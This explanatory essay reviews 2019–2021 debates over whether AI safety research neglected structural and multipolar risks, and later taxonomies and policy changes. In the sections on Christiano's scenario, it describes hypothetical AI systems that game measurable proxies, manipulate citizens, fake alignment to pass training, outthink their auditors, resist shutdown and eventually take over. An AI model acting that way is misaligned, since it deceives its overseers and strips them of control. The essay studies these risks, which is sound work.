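# Did AI safety neglect structural and multipolar risk? What researchers said around 2019, and whether they were right

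## What the dispute is about

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. AI governance is the study of the laws, institutions and political bargains that shape how people build and use AI. Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers in these two fields argued that their colleagues had too narrow an idea of how AI could go wrong. They said their colleagues usually pictured one powerful machine escaping its makers' control, and left out competition between companies and between states, the incentives that push careful people into careless choices, and the harm that could arise when many AI systems and many people interact.

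### The picture under criticism

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) disagreed with the stereotype of AI catastrophe, which he described in *What failure looks like* as a powerful and malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

In this story, roughly, one group builds a system about as capable as a person. The system then improves very quickly, perhaps by working on its own design, and rivals have no time to copy it. Its lead grows into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world. The system also has the wrong goal. The goal need not be malicious; it is enough that it omits something people need, because by then nobody else is strong enough to correct it.

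Each step can fail separately. Rivals might keep up, the improvement might take years, or the harm might occur even if no system has a goal its owner would object to. The critics attacked different steps, and most of the vocabulary of the dispute exists to distinguish them.

### The terms

Analysts in 2019 commonly sorted the dangers of AI into two kinds. *Accident risk* is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers did not intend, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. *Misuse risk* is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a fraudster uses it to write thousands of convincing emails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) added a third kind, *structural risk*, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. This is harm that arises because AI changes the incentives and environment in which people act, or because existing incentives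 shape how people build and use AI.

One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. A country deters attack by keeping some weapons that would survive a first strike, for instance on submarines. If AI helps a rival track those submarines, the country may feel it has to escalate first in a crisis. This makes war more likely, even though nobody has misused anything and every machine works properly. Putting a more patient person in charge on one side might change very little. The two authors offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accidents and misuse, since an accident can also have structural causes.

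Two more terms describe how many powers there are. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses *singleton* for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. In a *multipolar scenario*, several AI systems or AI-equipped powers coexist and none controls the rest, as would happen if the United States and China each had AI of about equal strength. Neither term implies disaster. Bostrom thought that a good singleton could end arms races and that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation at once.

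"Structural" and "multipolar" mean different things, though people in this dispute sometimes come close to treating them as synonyms. A company with no serious rival in AI can still release an unsafe product because its investors are impatient. This is a structural risk involving only one AI system. If two AI systems with goals that nobody intended fought each other over the planet, the scenario would be multipolar, but it would also be an accident in the traditional sense.

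*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days or months, as when a laboratory has a human-level system in March and a vastly superhuman one in April, and slow if it takes years. In a slow takeoff, competitors, regulators and the public live for some time with increasingly capable systems.

Older texts need careful reading because writers have used "fast" and "slow" takeoff differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* surveys the usage and lists a dozen or so meanings. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than the world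 economy has ever grown, so this is slow only compared with a fast takeoff. A five-year transition could count as slow for Christiano and moderate for Bostrom.

The speed of AI progress is also a separate question from the number of powers. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against the one-machine story years before 2019, thought AI might double the world economy in months but still expected no single project to leave the rest behind. The two are still connected. Christiano granted that if takeoff were fast enough, his own expectations would start to resemble the stereotype, because AI would have less time to spread through the world before the trouble began.

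The last term is *intent alignment*. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system as aligned in this sense when it is trying to do what its user or operator wants it to do. The definition covers only the system's aim, so an aligned system can still make mistakes. For example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is still aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Correcting that belief would not make the assistant more aligned, though it would make it a better assistant.

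The definition describes a relation between one system and its operator. It leaves open what happens when thousands of aligned systems serve thousands of operators who want incompatible things. Much of the dispute is about how much trouble that would cause.

### The statements and their authors

Five texts contain the main statements of the criticism:

- February 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that talk of accidents and misuse leaves out structure.
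- March 2019: Christiano describes how people could lose control of the world slowly, without a sudden coup by one machine.
- May 2020: Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that research on one person and one AI system is not enough.
- November 2020: Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argues that progress on alignment will not by itself prevent extinction.
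- March 2021: Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells stories of extinction in which no single person or machine is the cause.

(The third item has two dates in circulation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, or CHAI, announced it on 30 May 2020, in CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), while the title page of the common version has June 11.)

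All five authors worked in or close to the field they were criticising. Allan Dafoe was an associate professor at Oxford and directed the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a research fellow at Georgetown, and was affiliated with Dafoe's centre. Christiano worked at OpenAI, a leading AI laboratory. Andrew Critch was a research scientist at CHAI and had previously been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field. David Krueger was at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montréal.

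They had different targets. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, complained about how policy analysts classify risks. Critch and Krueger addressed AI researchers and complained about their choice of technical problems. Christiano was correcting how people picture an AI catastrophe. A reply that answers one of these statements may therefore not answer the others, and judging whether AI safety neglected these risks requires specifying which part of the field neglected them and in what way.

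### Three meanings of "neglect"

Someone who says a field neglected a danger may mean that nobody mentioned it. One clear passage from the right period is enough to refute that claim, though a single obscure passage is little evidence of what most researchers had in mind.

Some of the critics did not make this claim. Christiano remarked in passing that none of his concerns was new. In the March 2021 post, Critch listed earlier writing on the kind of process that worried him, then complained that the subject was getting too little technical attention.

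That complaint is about neglect in another sense, that people mentioned the danger but nobody worked on it. The evidence is research output, such as papers, published agendas, and the projects that organisations staffed and funded. Measuring that output is hard because it requires deciding whose work to include. Many computer scientists study what happens when several learning systems interact, but according to Critch, few of them were thinking about human extinction. The field looks busy if their work is included and close to empty if it isn't. The same problem arises with political scientists who study arms races but have never written about AI.

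Finally, neglect can mean that a danger got less work than its importance warranted. Counting papers can't settle this, because the answer also depends on how likely the danger is, how bad it would be, whether research would help, and whether other people would do that research anyway. Two readers could agree on how much work had been done and still disagree about whether it was enough. Christiano suspected a disagreement of this kind when he commented on Critch's November 2020 post. He thought most of Critch's unusual views came from unusual estimates of how large the various risks were.

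Critch's scores illustrate the difference between a research area that gets little work and one that gets too little. In a table he called entirely subjective, he rated areas out of ten for how neglected they were and for how much they would help to prevent extinction. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be a decision-maker, got 8 for neglect in 2020 and 3 for helpfulness. Research on holding AI systems and their makers to account got 7 for neglect and 8 for helpfulness. Agent foundations was more neglected judging by output alone, but someone with Critch's priorities would probably still assign an extra researcher to accountability.

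### Why insiders' statements count, and why they need checking

What a few members of the field said about it deserves weight alongside the documents, because a good deal of the thinking in AI safety never reached a journal. Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that much of the writing on extinction risk from AI was still informal or non-technical. Insiders had heard the conversations, read the drafts, and seen which proposals colleagues took up and which they ignored. They could also report what the field took for granted, which people seldom write down.

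There are ordinary reasons to be cautious about claims of neglect, since they are also arguments for doing more of something. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, concluded that AI policy needed more social scientists, and Critch and Krueger set out twenty-nine research directions. They may well have been right, because people tend to work on what they believe others have missed, but their account of what everyone else was doing comes from advocates. Writers can also find a "stereotyped image" useful to argue against, whether or not any particular colleague believed in it.

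The five statements are also not fully independent. Critch wrote or co-wrote three of them, and in the last he cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI, where Christiano worked, for institutional support. Agreement within such a small group might reflect a fact that all of its members could see, or an opinion that had spread among them.

Some of their claims can be checked. Critch and Krueger write that technical safety research had focused mainly on one person giving tasks to one AI system. This is a claim about published work, and they name five earlier research agendas that anyone can read. Claims about what colleagues had in mind are harder to test. The best available check is what those colleagues wrote at the time, before anyone had accused them of leaving something out.

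### Two replies

One reply is that the literature had already discussed these dangers. Bostrom, for example, wrote in 2005 about arms races and harmful evolutionary pressures in a world without a singleton, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar scenarios.

The other reply is that most multipolar failures are alignment failures. On this view, people whose AI systems tried to do what they wanted could use them to run their firms, governments and negotiations. They could then handle their conflicts with one another much as they do now, with better help.

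The reply from older literature is mostly about whether anyone had mentioned the danger. Even if it is completely right, it doesn't settle whether anyone had worked on the danger. The reply from alignment is about importance, and if it is right, the field may have been right to spend most of its effort on alignment. Christiano was among those who argued for this second reply in the comments under Critch's November 2020 post, though his own 2019 essay is one of the five statements on the other side.

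## Zwetsloot and Dafoe: accidents and misuse leave out structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made the earliest and mildest of the five statements. By February 2019, governments had adopted nearly twenty national AI plans, Canada and France had launched an international panel on AI, and the US Congress had created a national security commission on AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were glad that many of these efforts covered risk, but worried that the people running them would consider only accidents and misuse.

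### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that this list draws attention to whatever happened just before the harm, when somebody misused a system or a system did something unexpected. The remedies that come to mind then apply to the same moment: ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprit. The causes often go back much further, and there are more places to intervene.

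Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways made a catastrophe more likely even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

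Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural problems by asking whether the harm would have been much less likely if one person had been different. For example, a would-be attacker might have had better motives or no access to the technology, or an engineer might have been more patient and competent. If so, it makes sense to think about misuse or accidents. But they argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. They compare this with an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

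### Influence in both directions

AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, as in the example of the rival that learns to track submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that the resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons, though they admit that it remains to be seen how plausible the scenario is. They see a similar danger in cyber conflict, where many analysts feared that AI would strengthen attackers more than defenders. A government that expects this has a stronger reason to break into a rival's networks before a crisis, even if only to learn about possible attacks. The rival may be unable to tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack, so both sides have reason to escalate quickly. In the economy, they suggest that AI might favour large companies until they become monopolies, encourage companies to replace workers with machines, or make personal data easier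 to collect and sell.

The situation people work in can also change how they build and use AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned that brake off because they feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

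The one-person test can give two answers in this case. If one engineer had insisted on leaving the brake on, the pedestrian would probably have lived, so on one reading this was an ordinary accident. But the pressure on the unit would have remained, and another shortcut might have killed someone else, so on a second reading the risk was structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the second reading because they ask about the level of risk. They concede that more and better engineers might have helped, so they aren't claiming that incentives explain everything.

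A national government can relieve this kind of pressure through regulation and liability law, since each company then knows that its rivals must obey the same rules, but nobody has that authority over states. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He still thought the United States would pursue them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

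### Whom the article criticised

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that analysts "have done a good job" on misuse and accidents. They want those analysts, and the officials in charge of policy initiatives, to consider structural risks as well. They mention technical safety research only in passing, noting that people who work on accidents try to make AI systems more robust and easier to interpret. They don't criticize that work, and they don't discuss superintelligence or human extinction.

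The article is therefore weak evidence that alignment researchers neglected anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also acknowledged earlier work on structural dangers. They said other analysts had already described the threat to nuclear deterrence, and researchers had linked AI to monopoly, unemployment and the loss of privacy. They thought these dangers still lacked sustained attention from people with the right training. They partly blamed their own profession, since social scientists, with exceptions mainly in economics, had been slow to take an interest in AI.

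Dafoe criticised people worried about extinction more directly in 2020, writing for longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future. He said many of them approach AI governance from a superintelligence perspective, in which the main challenge is an AI agent vastly more capable than any human. He described two alternatives. In the ecology perspective, many kinds of AI systems coexist, some like agents and others more like services or companies. One of his examples is Hanson's *The Age of Em*, where machine minds displace people economically without a superintelligence ever taking over. The general-purpose-technology perspective treats AI as something like electricity or the steam engine. On this view, even mundane AI could reduce labour's share of income, make repression easier, shift military power between countries and weaken nuclear deterrence.

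Dafoe wrote that most analysts who start from superintelligence think of risk as accident or misuse, and that structural dangers are easier to see from the other two perspectives. For example, the combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to name one person whose better behaviour would have prevented them. He suspected that people concerned about extinction prefer the superintelligence perspective because it describes new, concrete ways for humans to lose all power, in which the cause is close to the effect.

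This is much closer to an accusation of neglect than anything in the 2019 article. But Dafoe acknowledged that longtermists had considered competition. He wrote that the superintelligence perspective already included the fear that developers in a winner-take-all race would cut corners on safety, which earlier researchers had modeled mathematically. He also credited Bostrom, Christiano and Hanson with versions of what he called value erosion, in which competitors give up things they value that slow them down. His objection was to how people divided their effort. He thought work on an indirect cause of extinction could be worth as much as work on a direct one, just as a campaign against smoking can save more lives than better chemotherapy.

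One reader disputed the premise that competition works against safety. The reader argued that people pay extra for safer cars and baby products, and that competition makes a product too dangerous mainly when the danger falls on outsiders. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help anyone win. He defined competitive pressure as how much extra investment raises a competitor's chance of winning if the rival's investment stays fixed. The pressure is low for someone far ahead or hopelessly behind. It can be very high when two competitors are level, and they then move resources into winning and away from everything else they care about. Dafoe agreed that danger to outsiders makes this much worse, but thought it could happen even when competitors endangered only themselves.

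### Is structure a kind of risk?

Once the term "structural risk" caught on, people began to use it for different things. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, recommended treating structure primarily as a way of looking at risks. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential) is structural, because any risk can have structural causes. But we can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular danger, or how much safer people would be if those incentives changed.

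They kept two overlapping groups, which correspond to the two directions of influence in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, or misinformation that people produce with a language model researchers released for the sake of their reputations. The second is risks that hardly look like AI risks but that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war.

Clarke and Whittlestone put Christiano's story of gradually losing control in the first group, and in a footnote they equate structure with Critch's agent-agnostic processes. They also say that Christiano's story is neither accident nor misuse, since competent people with no bad intentions could bring it about. This seems doubtful, because they begin by defining accident risk as risk from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, and the systems in a story about alignment failure arguably do that. The story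 isn't an accident only if an accident requires somebody to be incompetent.

A commenter objected to calling the Uber crash simply an accident, because the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. The author who replied agreed, noted that the post had also named bad incentives as a cause, and by then thought the scheme added more confusion than it removed. Things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or bad incentives, often all three together, and it is unclear what would make a case "mostly" one of them.

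Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, accepts the term "structural" but objects to "accident" and "misuse". (X-risk is short for existential risk.) "Accident" suggests to him that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious intended it. He expects something more ordinary, with fairly selfish people accepting some risk to the whole world in return for a large benefit to themselves. Lawyers have terms for what lies between malice and bad luck, including recklessness, negligence and foreseen side effects.

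Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change, and he was dismayed that so few people in AI safety agreed. He also said that the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, are full of races and of teams that talk themselves into cutting corners. If he is right about the stories, Yudkowsky's readers had read about the structural causes and paid them little attention. That would support both the claim that earlier writers had mentioned these dangers and the complaint that few people took them up.

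Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, took the words to imply almost the opposite. He commented that when a company sells a dangerous product, people who talk about "accidents" tend to blame the company, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. To him, "structural" suggests that no person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but feared that talk of accidents would make people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less careful.

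Another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, defended the distinction because newcomers keep misunderstanding him. When he warns them that AI could kill everyone, they assume he means someone will order it to, and he needs a way to say that it could happen without such an order. He also pointed out that calling something an accident doesn't rule out blame, since an official commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island", the nuclear plant, assigned plenty of it. Much of this dispute is about connotations. Yet Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover everything. He described two countries that each use AI to win a war, with humanity dying in the crossfire. Each AI would be doing what its generals asked, and he would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

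Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, extended Clarke and Whittlestone's scheme. His first group covers social causes of AI hazards, such as a race that leads a company to release a system before testing it properly. The second covers AI systems that change society, such as social media algorithms. He added harmful feedback loops, in which each change encourages the next, as when distrust between two states makes them rush AI into their armed forces, which increases the distrust.

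Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem, and he holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He includes the use of AI to design a bioweapon, a standard example of misuse. He may well be right, but the broader the category becomes, the less readers learn from hearing that a risk belongs to it. Some of the trouble goes back to the original article, which presented structure as a perspective but gave it a name that made it look like a third kind of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. As a perspective, it holds up fairly well against these criticisms. It gives readers a question to ask about any danger but no way to add dangers up, so a claim like Krueger's about the large majority of the risk is hard to test.

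### The category in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind nevertheless adopted structural risk as a category. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Dafoe, who had moved to DeepMind, was one of the authors. They name four areas of risk:

- misuse, where the user is the adversary;
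- misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will;
- structural risks, which come from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems.

The old category of accidents is now split in two, depending on what the system knows. Harm counts as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it. This is recognisably the 2019 test, extended to machines. A summary in the same paper instead describes structural risk as harm for which "no single agent is at fault". The two definitions don't always cover the same harms. Most people would say that the engineers who switched off the brake were at fault, but the pressure on them was also a cause.

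Shah and colleagues then set structural risks aside. They call them "a much bigger category" and say that each risk often needs its own approach. They also think an AI developer is badly placed to address these risks, because the remedies often involve new norms or institutions. In a footnote, they also count as structural most harms from what Critch and Krueger called multi/multi failures, which involve many people and many AI systems. They still expect some of their technical work to help indirectly. For example, if developers can train a model to follow any specification, regulators can demand that models follow a fairly loose one.

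Their reasons concern who can do the work and do not make the risks any smaller. Someone who thinks the field neglects structural risk could accept all of them and still ask who is working on it. A paper on technical methods can reasonably leave that work to others, and the authors say plainly that technical solutions are only half of the picture. Still, Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced structure as a question to ask about every risk, while the technical plan treats it as a separate area and leaves it out. The plan partly guards against this problem by warning that its areas overlap and do not cover everything.

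Governments have settled on somewhat different terms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The chapter on systemic risks has two parts, one on jobs and one on human autonomy. Neither nuclear stability nor competition between developers has its own section among the risks. This is partly because the 2026 edition has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. But the report mostly uses "systemic" to mean AI's effects on society, and it has no risk category for the other half of the 2019 argument, which was about how competition affects the people who build AI.

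Even after this criticism, some writers still start from two dangers, misalignment and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do what people with terrible aims want. At the end they turn to social factors and conclude that good governance seems essential. This is only one paper, so we can't tell from it how common the framing is.

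### Anthropic's conditional pause

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually explicit example of structure affecting AI. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, linked levels of AI capability to safeguards and required the company to wait if its models became more capable before those safeguards were ready. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

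Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The overall danger depends on every leading developer, so if one stops while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research. The company says that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An appendix explains what it will still do, and the first two of these promises apply only to models capable enough to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields:

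- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

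None of these includes a promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competitive pressure in Dafoe's sense is strongest. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still contains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The research institute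 RAND considers that level of security currently unachievable.

Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that earlier versions had allowed Anthropic to withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but granted that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to its commitments.

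Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work at GovAI, the governance centre that Dafoe once directed, at first disliked the change. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they note that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were lax. Now it promises less, and will do more if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. They think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and they fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if collective action is really the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it has.

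Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals, although it still largely assesses its own work. The two had doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about the constraints to a promise it would not keep.

Anthropic is in effect saying that it faces a structural risk and that changing its own behaviour would not make the world safer. It has an interest in believing this, and Shah's worry about the word applies, since a structural explanation can also serve as an excuse. The argument assumes that other developers would carry on if Anthropic paused. Williams and Freund think a pause might have been a credible warning and prompted others to act. Anthropic's history gives them some support, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted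 broadly similar policies within months of its first one. However, copying a policy is much easier than halting development, and nobody has yet seen how rivals would respond if a leading company stopped.

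## Christiano: losing control slowly

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described how AI could cause harm even if every machine worked properly. A month later, Christiano asked what would happen if people used AI throughout society before anyone had solved intent alignment. In the first part of his answer, humanity goes out "with a whimper" as people slowly lose their influence over events. In the second, it goes out "with a bang" when many automated systems fail together.

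### Part I: getting what you measure

Christiano begins the first part of *What failure looks like* with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever ones work. But someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't rely on trial and error. The answer depends on what kind of society Alice would help to create, and no quick result will show whether the advice was good, so the adviser has to understand the question. Christiano gives other examples of this contrast, such as increasing your wealth on paper versus increasing your real control over resources.

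Machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expects it to help much more with goals that are easy to measure than with goals that are hard to measure. Companies and governments already favour goals they can measure, and AI would push them further in that direction.

One of his examples is policing. Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce complaints and to make residents report feeling safer. These figures are proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for residents' safety. For a while, the system sends officers to the right streets, crime falls, and complaints fall with it. But preventing crime is only one way to reduce complaints, and a system that keeps searching will find others. Christiano expects that it will eventually create a false sense of security, hide police failures, suppress complaints, and coerce or manipulate citizens.

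One commenter imagined a system that makes the crime report form longer so that fewer crimes get reported, and thought someone would quickly notice. Christiano also expects people to spot such tricks for a time, choose better proxies and ban the worst behaviour. But eventually the systems grow too complicated for people to do this unaided. The city then needs a second AI system to check the first, and it has to train that one on something measurable too, perhaps how satisfied the auditors are with its reports. By this stage, any large reform also has to overcome millions of systems that are each pursuing some simple goal.

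In Christiano's story, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Many people will vaguely sense it, but well-informed people will honestly disagree, partly because incomes will rise for a while. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily. People's intentions will have less and less effect on what happens because human reasoning, even if it gets no worse, can't compete with methods refined by trial and error.

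Some of this already happens without AI, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and others pointed out in the comments. Another commenter asked why powerful AI would make it worse, since a truly general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong given how machine learning works, not a necessary feature of AI. Part I is therefore a forecast about one family of methods, and it would be much less convincing if researchers learned to train systems on hard-to-measure goals. Christiano thought this would, in a real sense, require solving alignment.

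### Part II: systems that seek influence

Part II is about what training might produce by accident. A training run tries out a huge number of policies, or rules for deciding what to do, and keeps adjusting the ones that score well. If one of them aims to gain influence and understands its situation, it will score well, because developers keep and use the systems that do. A commenter gave the example of a policy that aims to have many paperclips in the very long run and can work out that it needs a good score now. Developers who look only at the score can't tell this policy from one that shares their aims.

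Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. They might be common, because many different goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, and it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any policy is sophisticated enough to fake it. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

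Such systems would be hard to remove. If people give more power to the systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to get power. Tests help only while the testers can outthink the systems they are testing. Once the testers need AI to do that, they depend on AI trained in the same kind of way.

Officials in the city may one day discover what the policing system has been doing and try to shut it down, and the system may respond by seizing resources and defending itself. Christiano expects occasional failures like this and expects people to understand broadly what they mean. But the total danger will be hard to estimate and may be expensive to reduce. If people are good at stopping small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

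In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends on so many automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. An influence-seeking system does best by behaving well until that point, but may then gain more from a breakdown. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes a few systems fail. Those failures create a situation unlike anything in the other systems' training, so more of them fail. Unlike after an ordinary disaster, people still face many capable systems that they probably can't get rid of. Christiano also allows for a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and the automated forces ignore it.

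The alignment researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the systems would fail together in this way. The most influential ones would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have reason to police each other. He pointed out that humanity might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without any strong agreement. AI systems might also act because they expected people to take their influence back. Ngo thought the systems would probably become able to do this at some point, but he remained unsure that things would go badly this way. The shock in Christiano's story explains why the failures would happen at the same time. Whether enough systems would gain from a breakdown depends on details he leaves open.

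### What the essay is evidence of

Christiano names nobody who believed in the "stereotyped image" he attacks, and it could be the image in films and newspapers as easily as the one his colleagues held. His attack therefore doesn't show that the field had the wrong picture. He also says the concerns weren't novel, but he gives no references, so his remark is weak evidence about earlier writing. One reader complained that it was unclear whether he was summarising published work or ideas familiar in his own circle.

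He also keeps more of the old story than his opening suggests. He writes that a fast takeoff would create much the same basic problems, but inside one laboratory instead of across the world. A later reader described Part II as the classic "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. In Christiano's version, though, the turn happens piecemeal, in many systems at once.

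Christiano makes his most important qualification near the start, calling these the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". The essay therefore doesn't support the view that AI systems could ruin the world while doing what their owners want, a view he disputed with Critch in 2021. In a later comment he classed the catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of misaligned power-seeking. He was arguing that people pictured alignment failure wrongly, and his story is a reason to do more alignment research. The essay does show that someone near the centre of the field had thought hard about a world with many AI systems. Others took the story seriously enough to ask researchers in a 2021 survey how likely each part was.

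### Disputes in the comments

Wei Dai thought the dangers of AI were too varied for one story to cover, and he listed five more scenarios. In one, people use AI for propaganda so powerful that everyone becomes "effectively insane". In another, AI systems might merge their goals or become copies of each other, so an economy run by AI could grow far larger than human organisations can before coordination becomes too difficult.

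Christiano called two of the five scenarios aggravating factors and the other three separate problems, not about intent alignment as such, though aligned AI might help people deal with them. Wei Dai found this sorting odd. He saw the propaganda scenario as an extreme case of Part I and the merging economy as a separate problem, while Christiano had them the other way round. Dai also worried that a vivid story about one danger would make readers forget the rest, which comes close to accusing the essay itself of neglect. Christiano had said that he was describing only what happens if intent alignment fails. That is a fair answer, but it means he deliberately left out some of what the other critics cared about.

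Carl Shulman, another longtime researcher, objected that the gentle phrasing misled people. A Vox article had described Part I as humans becoming irrelevant to the machines they had made, with no armies taking over. Shulman pointed out that any effective army would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have overwhelming force. Christiano agreed that Vox had misunderstood him, and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He accepted that robot armies mattered in Part II, but thought that in Part I developers could probably train systems that actually avoided killing people. He feared that talk of killer robots would make the problem sound as easy as telling an AI system not to kill anyone.

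Part I covers the last period in which people could still have prevented disaster. He then made a larger concession, that this period might seem brief to an onlooker. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon afterwards, perhaps in about a year. So the loss of control may be slow only compared with a takeover that lasts days, and it could still end in a takeover by force.

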